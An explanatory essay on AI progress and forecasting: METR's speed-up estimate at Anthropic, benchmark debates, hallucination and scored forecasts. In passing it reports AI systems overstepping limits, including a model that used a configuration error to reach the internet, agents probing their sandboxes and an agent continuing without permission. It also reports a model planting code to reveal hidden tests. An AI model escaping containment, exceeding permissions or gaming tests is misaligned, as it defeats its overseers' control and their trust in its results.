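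METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times on the company's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress over the next year, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

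In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions of METR's report. He defended removing much of the report's evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A better AI model can speed up research, which leads to better methods and so to a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress even if developers stopped adding people and chips. To find its strength, they multiply three quantities:

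- how fast methods improve compared with how fast research effort grows
- how much research effort rises with each point on Epoch's index
- how many points the index gains from better methods

Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1. The first quantity is estimated at 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the last at 6.5. Successive improvements therefore get larger only if each extra point on the index increases research effort by more than about 15%.

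They estimate the actual increase from a claim by Anthropic's staff that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 gives a 9% increase in productivity per point, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.56, so an initial improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.56, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. If Claude had only doubled productivity, the total would be about 1.4. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled therefore doesn't contradict the paper.

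The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, though. If methods improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% is enough. The rate may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the sixteen points, the recent rate would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining.

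Even then, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but not the other. The total cost falls by only about half, and almost all of what remains is the cost of the unimproved stage. AI may also improve faster at work that a computer can check, including much of AI research, than at jobs that depend on judgement. Progress on benchmarks could then accelerate while many users notice little difference.

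### Deliberate pauses

Developers also sometimes slow down on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it tested and strengthened its security. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood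 Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told both groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's pause was still in force at the end of November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the delay would last at least six weeks and was not a response to any incident. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

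Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date for training and won't see when it begins. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9.

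At the growth rates above, six weeks of progress adds about two points to Epoch's index, and the delay should set progress back by less than that because other work continues. After a single pause, progress can resume at the same rate, but regular waiting periods could slow it for longer. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, such a rule would directly limit its main cause.

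### Carlini's case for wide error bars

Carlini argued in March 2025 that the evidence was consistent with very different futures. He wouldn't be surprised if language models could do most economically useful thinking better than human experts within three to five years, or if after five years they were cheaper and better only in "normal" ways. He expected something in between, but thought nobody should rule out either outcome.

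Spending on the largest training runs has risen enormously, and models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to solving difficult mathematics. This might mean that scaling works and should continue. It might equally mean that developers have relied on brute force and that progress will slow as soon as they run out of money.

For the second possibility, Carlini compared AI with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, and by the end of the 1960s it had put people on the moon. The share then halved within five years and never recovered. When Carlini wrote, nobody had walked on the moon since 1972, though someone extending the earlier trend might have expected a moon base within a few years. Progress stalled because voters stopped seeing a reason to pay, not because rockets had reached a technical limit.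 AI, unlike the space programme, has customers, which makes a similar collapse less likely, but investors could still decide that sales will never justify the cost.

To explain how rapid growth could continue, he compared AI to computer chips, which engineers use to design better chips. AI might similarly improve itself by writing code or producing training data for its successors. He admitted that he expected some fundamental obstacle to exponential growth but had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

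Carlini also said that if progress was going to continue, he would expect somebody to show within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. This was a weak test, because by his own account r1 had already done almost exactly that. His signs of a plateau were more demanding. They included more models like GPT-4.5, which was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and funding that dried up within a year or two.

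The evidence since then has so far pointed to rapid progress. The best models' time horizons rose from about an hour to about 12 hours in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and AI appears to have made a real contribution to research at Anthropic. But his forecast runs until at least March 2028, and a trend that relies on ever more money can look strong until shortly before the money stops, as NASA's did in 1965.

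## Which limitations have gone away and which have lasted

Even if developers keep getting more money and computing power, the fault someone is complaining about may remain. The third premise of the argument from progress is that progress removes this kind of fault, and whether that is true depends on what causes the fault.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for a refund. It may have misread the policy, or the shop may never have given it the policy. It might get the answer right if it reasoned for ten minutes, but the shop won't pay for that. Or it may have guessed because the shop told it never to leave a customer without an answer. A better model would help with the misreading, but not necessarily with the other problems.

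| Kind of limitation | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Losing count of the objects in a short story | More or better training, or more time to reason |
| Lack of information or access | Not knowing a policy that nobody supplied | The document, a search tool or permission to use a system |
| Cost | A correct answer that takes $500 of computing | Cheaper chips or a more efficient model |
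| Conflict between goals | An agent that finishes more jobs by asking permission less often | A decision about which goal comes first, or a method that serves both |
| Mathematical limit | Calling a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time | Nothing, though people can change the task |

Mathematical limits usually rule out less than they seem to. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But programmers have tools that can work this out for many of the programs people actually write.

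We can often find the cause of a failure by changing one condition at a time. If a chatbot answers correctly once we give it the relevant policy, the error came from missing information, and fixing it didn't require a better model.

### Gary Marcus's questions

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, published a list of easy prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. When told that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that training ever larger models on text had been given a fair test and had so far failed, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

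Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on an improved version of GPT-3 in June 2022. In *My Bet* he counted five to seven correct answers out of the nine he had quoted, depending on how strictly they were judged. He then tried six prompts from an August 2020 article in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised the original GPT-3, and he scored the newer model at four and a half out of six. In one of these prompts, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice containing a spoonful of grape juice. The original model had continued, "You are now dead," while the newer model had the person take a sip to check the taste.

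He described a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a new model fails, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He thought that Marcus's examples couldn't be evidence of what the models permanently lacked, since the failures kept getting fixed. But he didn't claim that this proved Marcus wrong, because a chatbot from the 1960s could also have its silliest mistakes fixed one by one without becoming intelligent.

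In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that some of his examples no longer worked and that models were now more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he denied that the general problems had gone. He and Davis had sorted these problems into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he believed that the models still lacked any internal picture of the world. He offered to bet that, given a day with the future GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of new failures of the same kinds. Davis had just found one in GPT-3. Asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, it reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months.

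### Testing the whole list again

Alexander had rerun only questions that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus reran all 80 or so of their examples in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). By their grading, the old version had passed 45% of the tests and the new one passed 50%. The new version gave far fewer bizarre answers but got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

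Retesting a model only on the questions it failed can make it look improved when it hasn't changed. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 80 questions right, it will fail about 40 on the first run. Someone who reruns only those will see about 20 correct answers and may conclude that the model has improved, but rerunning the questions it got right would have turned up about 20 new mistakes.

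But their result doesn't show that GPT-3 had barely improved, either. With 80 questions, chance could easily move the score by ten points in either direction. They also graded strictly. One answer sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon to eat soup with, but it counted as a failure because it added that a fork might do.

Alexander turned down the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. He argued that if GPT-2 could answer some reasoning questions and GPT-3 could answer more, Marcus needed a reason to think improvement would stop short of human level. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. Since nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a part of the mind that adults have, he suspected that reasoning develops gradually, as simple pattern-matching builds up into deeper kinds.

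By this point they were arguing more about methods than about mistakes. Alexander put the chance that human-level AI would need a new paradigm at 60%, and the chance that it would need the hand-built symbolic reasoning that Marcus favours at 34%. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put them at 90% and 80%. Asked to name something that even a GPT-10 would do badly without new ideas, he chose following whole novels and films and answering subtle questions about the characters' motives. This is a prediction about a specific skill, but it applies only to a GPT-10 that differs from GPT-3 in size alone. Nobody is likely to build that model, so the prediction will probably never be tested.

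### What GPT-4 did with the old questions

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A user gave it the fifteen prompts from Alexander's post and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it answered all of them correctly. Commenters objected that the questions had become famous, so the answers, or at least discussions of them, might have been in its training text. One commenter reworded a couple of the questions and GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorisation.

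The same commenters quickly found a new mistake. When asked for the third letter of the third word of a sentence, GPT-4 chose the wrong word. Some blamed the fact that language models receive text in chunks, often whole words, rather than as individual letters. If they were right, the mistake came partly from missing information rather than poor reasoning, and GPT-3's successors could have become much better at logic and still made spelling mistakes.

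Critics also kept finding failures in reasoning itself. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) acknowledged that GPT-4 was a very substantial improvement on its predecessor, but after testing it on 21 new problems, he concluded that it could not reason. So Marcus would probably have won his bet, and Alexander was right not to take it.

Both men's main claims held up because they were about different things. Particular errors tended to disappear with the next model, but people could still find new errors of the same general kind. The second claim is also true of humans, so it isn't very informative without an error rate. Marcus had partly conceded that the rate matters when he guessed that GPT-4 would make fewer absurd mistakes per attempt, and that confusing it might take three paragraphs instead of one. For someone who uses the model to answer short questions, that would be most of the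 improvement they wanted.

It's also unclear whether size fixed the errors. The GPT-3 that Alexander tested had received extra training on following instructions. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* credits later gains on such tasks to reasoning models, which can double-check their work, and describes them as language models with a lot of additional reinforcement learning. Alexander could call that an improvement to the same kind of system, while Marcus could call it the new idea he had asked for. The distinction matters for forecasting because a fix that needed a new method was less certain to arrive.

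The psychologist Steven Pinker took a position between them in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He admitted that large networks had proved his intuitions wrong and allowed that each new model might avoid the last one's mistakes. But he thought that continuing a text was a different task from expressing an intention, which he said was why nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email. People now use its successors to answer email, so either the two tasks were less different than he thought or further training overcame the difference.

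### A fox wearing lipstick

Alexander had his own bet, about AI-generated images. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw everything in a complicated prompt but mixed up the relations between them. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the mistakes showed DALL-E 2 lacked a real model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as solving AI as a whole.

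They bet $100 on five prompts, including the fox and a llama with a bell on its tail. Under the terms given in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best image generator would make ten pictures for each prompt on June 1, 2025. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

These terms were generous. A generator that got only one picture in fifteen right would have had about an even chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and so about an even chance of winning the bet.

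After only three months, Alexander used pictures from Google's Imagen to claim he had won. Readers complained, and professional raters at the company Surge then accepted just one of the five. In January 2024 they accepted two from DALL-E 3. That December, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* claimed four out of five for a later Google model, though Alexander would have given it three. When the bet fell due, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

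All five prompts, set three years earlier, worked on the first try, which is much better than the bet required. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from an ordinary lack of skill. But Alexander's original guess of a few months was badly wrong, and a designer who had relied on it would have waited almost three years. He had also been too ready to see success in the first pictures, which is why it helped to have other people judge them.

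Alexander then asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. It got some of this wrong. Alexander compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once, and suggested that a system that drew one part at a time and checked it against the prompt might succeed. He admitted he couldn't prove this. The limit had risen from about three related objects to about six, which is progress but doesn't show that there is no limit.

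### A row of zeros

One commenter in the GPT-4 discussion sensibly suggested that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. ARC-AGI-2, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, looked like such a benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle, and that the average person scored 60%.

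Language models scored almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In April 2025, a critic who expected no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 listed seven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, gave each a score of 0.0%, and observed that a chart would be mostly a flat line. Others replied that two of the scores were actually 0.8% and 1.5%, and that newer models had begun to score a few per cent. In May, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) called the benchmark the best available measure of progress towards AGI and predicted that models would be only somewhat better in two years.

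The best entry in a competition that ended that November scored 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* then reported that the company Poetiq claimed 75% with a scaffold it had built around GPT-5.2. By the summer of 2026 GPT-5.6 scored above 90%, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and in September OpenAI gave its own figure of 95% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores come from different sets of puzzles and different set-ups, so they don't form a precise trend, but differences in set-up alone could not explain a rise from 3% to 95% in sixteen months.

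This may be partly because the test gives no marks for a partly correct grid. Suppose a solver has to get five separate things right in each puzzle and has the same chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each part right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 94% | 73% |
| 99% | 95% |

Going from 20% to 50% on the parts is the largest improvement in this table, but it adds only three points to the score, while going from 94% to 99% adds 22. A model could therefore improve a great deal while its score stayed near zero, for the same reason that small errors ruin long tasks.

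Scores of zero didn't prove that the models were improving, because a model that was learning nothing would also score zero. The critics could have checked for progress by looking at partial answers or an easier version of the test. In the same month that o3 failed to get above 3% on ARC-AGI-2, it scored 53% on the original ARC-AGI. This suggested that the newer test was too hard for the models at the time, but perhaps not by much.

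The zeros also came mostly from one kind of system. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates base language models, which answer in one go, from reasoning systems, which can work on a problem for longer. GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 are both base models. Scores stayed flat for base models and rose when reasoning systems arrived.

The critics mistakenly used a low score to predict how quickly the score would rise. They never claimed that a high score would prove a system generally intelligent, and the post about o3 explicitly denied that it would.

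### Forgetting the rules of the game

The models may still have learned to solve coloured grids and little else. One observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to these puzzles and might not carry over to real problems. Results on the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, gave some support to this worry. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often saw what a move did without grasping the general rule, or mistook the game for another one they knew. Sometimes they beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next. GPT-5.6, which had nearly mastered the grids, scored about twenty times as high as GPT-5.5 but still under 10%.

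Part of that low score came from the testing software rather than a lack of skill. In long games, the software dropped the oldest part of the record, so the model lost what it had seen and done earlier. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high, and wrote less, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and shorten old material into notes instead of losing it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, agreed that general settings available to every customer were fair.

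GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the record. Since the model was the same, most of its remaining failures under the standard conditions were memory failures that a different set-up could fix. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have attributed them to poor reasoning.

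A score that counts only finished games also ignores how many moves the player made, so a system that finished every game by trying thousands of moves at random would score as well as one that finished them all in a few. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore counts moves too, and reports that once Astra understood a game, it generally needed about as many moves as people do, or fewer.

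### False statements made with confidence

Language models produced made-up facts before ChatGPT, and they still do, which researchers call hallucination. It has become less common, as Mollick said in 2026, but it remains, while many faults that once looked just as basic have gone away.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at OpenAI, explains why a model can learn to spell but still get a stranger's birthday wrong. Spelling follows patterns that come up constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher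 who has seen many species only once should expect that there are others still to see.

A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks encourage guessing.

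OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on a set of difficult factual questions. o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher score if only accuracy counts. But if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini gets −51 points per hundred questions and the GPT-5 model gets −4.

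The paper proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is three points for a threshold of 75%. At that threshold, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold.

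A published hallucination rate also depends heavily on how it is defined. The GPT-5 model gave false answers to 26% of all the questions. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered a third falsely and declined the rest. For o4-mini, the two figures are 75% and 99%. Rates from different companies can be compared only if they use the same definition.

Hallucination is several limitations at once. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text and that nothing else implies, but a search tool can supply it. A model that declines to answer more often will sometimes withhold a correct answer, so developers have to choose how cautious it should be. General improvement in models helps with only some of these problems, which plausibly explains why hallucination has decreased slowly and hasn't disappeared.

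### Agents that go further than they were told

Agents that exceed their instructions may become a bigger problem as they get more skilful. Where a weak agent would stop at an obstacle, a stronger one may carry on without permission, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, or find a way around a limit that somebody set on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol planted code to reveal hidden tests, which takes more ability than failing the tests does.

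Finishing a task can conflict with staying within limits, so a higher score on Epoch's index is no reason to expect agents to stop overreaching. Developers can reward agents for staying within their limits, but an agent that asks about everything is of little use. They can also withhold passwords and network access, but this rules out some useful jobs along with some kinds of overreach. Better instructions help a little, but few people who ask for a report by Friday think to add that the agent mustn't invent a phone number to finish it.

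Using a computer by sight is a less clear case. The agent looks at a picture of the screen, decides where to click, and looks again. The CRUX agent missed obvious formatting errors in a screenshot for the App Store. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a new frontier in computer and browser use, but a leading model can still misclick too often to run a payroll system unsupervised. Some failures also have nothing to do with vision. For example, a model that saw the screen perfectly would still have been stuck at Apple's security dialogs.

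### Forecasting from difficulty

This makes it risky to forecast from a list of what AI can do today. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should instead ask how difficult each task is for a machine, considering how much computing it needs, how much training data exists and how easily someone can check the results. He accepts that extrapolation is often better for predicting how quickly AI will improve at tasks it can already do a little. His argument is about tasks it can't yet do at all, which have no trend to extrapolate.

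He gives examples of people who wrongly assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their day. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at jobs whose rules a programmer could write out. A few years later, when the best systems classified and predicted things, other economists treated AI as cheap prediction. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and making pictures.

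Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models can affect about 20% of work and that 23% of that would be profitable to automate, which comes to 4.6% of all work. If those tasks become about 15% cheaper, output rises by roughly 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better versions of 2024's chatbots, but expects most of the effect over ten years to come from tasks outside the 20%.

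His own method starts from the human brain, which he puts at about 10^15 calculations a second, or 10^24 over the billion seconds to age thirty. The largest AI training runs had passed that total about two years before he wrote. On this view, developers lack a learning method as good as the brain's. He supposes that finding one will take somewhere between the computing they have used so far, 10^26 to 10^30 calculations, and an upper limit for evolution of 10^45, with each of the 15 to 19 tenfold steps in between equally likely. He expects developers to cover three of these steps by 2030, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

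This calculation depends on the assumption that all the steps are equally likely, and nobody has much evidence for that. Judgements of difficulty have failed as badly as extrapolations. Vitor relied on one when he thought that putting the lipstick on the fox might require solving AI as a whole, and Dreyfus did the same when he wrote about chess. Both asked how a person does the task. Alexander, who called his own method dumb pattern-matching, just noticed that the faults on the last few lists had gone away.

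Erdil's version is better than Vitor's because it is based on what the task requires of a machine. It also implies that machines should become good at scientific reasoning sooner than at seeing and moving, which many people would find surprising. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at moving, but our ancestors didn't need to prove theorems. OpenAI's claim that Astra has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics fits this prediction, although the ease of checking mathematics would explain the result without the evolutionary argument.

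### New skills as well as better ones

Recent history gives little support for the common assumption that AI will get better at what it already does and stay useless at the rest. A three-year project in which AI writes the code and people do the planning, for example, would rely on that assumption. In 2021 models could write only short pieces of code and were unreliable at arithmetic. Four years later agents were writing programs by themselves. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year and was reconsidering by the summer, though the case turned out to be ambiguous.

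The skills people develop to work around a model's limitations can also become obsolete. In 2023, some people worked hard at wording prompts because a cleverly phrased request got much better results than a plain one. Newer models understand plain requests, so most of that skill is no longer useful.

The fact that some limitations have gone away doesn't mean that any particular missing skill is about to appear. We remember the skills that arrived, but nobody keeps a full list of those that people expected and didn't get. The manager with the three-year project would do better to test each new model on the planning and, when it fails, check whether it reasoned badly or hadn't been given the budget.

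## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score the claim that AI will only get better, because it gives no date or measure of progress. But some optimists and sceptics have made forecasts that include both, and many of those dates have now passed.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted future scores on several benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best model scored about 7%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt and the other researchers who created MATH had written that scores were rising very slowly as models got bigger, and that size alone would not be enough for high scores if this continued. The forecasters still expected 52%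 on MATH by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range of plausible scores would have gone as high as 50%.

A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the forecasters had thought scores as high as the first year's were very unlikely, and that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in a programming benchmark. The best model had solved none of these problems when *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a best score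 of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

A reader gave a reason for caution in a comment under that post. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model's score, but a more likely one when several companies' models take the test. The problems also change every few months, and a later set could be harder.

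In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. If 80% horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported in November for METR's time horizons, they would reach about 14 hours by the end of December. But METR has since changed its tasks, so it may be hard to say exactly how far off the panel was.

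A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so some members probably did much better than the median.

Even people who follow METR's chart closely have set their forecasts too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40. The next month METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which was more than she had predicted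 in January, though her revised guess was starting to look too high.

### One survey with both kinds of question

These examples suggest that people underestimate AI, but each covers only one or two measures. A survey by the AI Digest, an AI newsletter, is more useful because the same people forecast both test scores and wider effects for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the answers of the survey's 421 participants. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected fast progress.

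Their median forecasts were nearly exact for two of the five benchmarks, FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks). They were too low for OSWorld (simple computer use) and much too low for Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). Some participants had assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking.

The forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score was already about 72% when the forecasts were made, and some participants expected it to keep climbing quickly to around 90%, but it reached 80.9%. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later.

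The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26. Lower is better, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. These scores are no evidence that the participants had forecasting skill, but three questions are too few to rule it out.

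Survey participants' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the real figure at about $6.4 billion, though even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. But participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

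### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to the median forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, held when the writing began. Lifland also thought that a specific scenario could be worth working out even if it was unlikely. *AI 2027* therefore did not claim that 2027 was the date the whole group thought most likely.

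AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that rate, events the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months, in late 2027. The scenario would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before, which pushes these dates back by up to another year.

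The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group graded its own predictions, but it chose the lowest of these three figures.

The results behind the average vary widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. The leading company's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months instead of the predicted two. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

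METR's 80% horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve originally published, which contained an error. *AI 2027* can therefore look either accurate or much too fast, depending on which of the two forecasts is compared with the measurements.

The group also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR also estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic in October, but it measured gains on benchmarks, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

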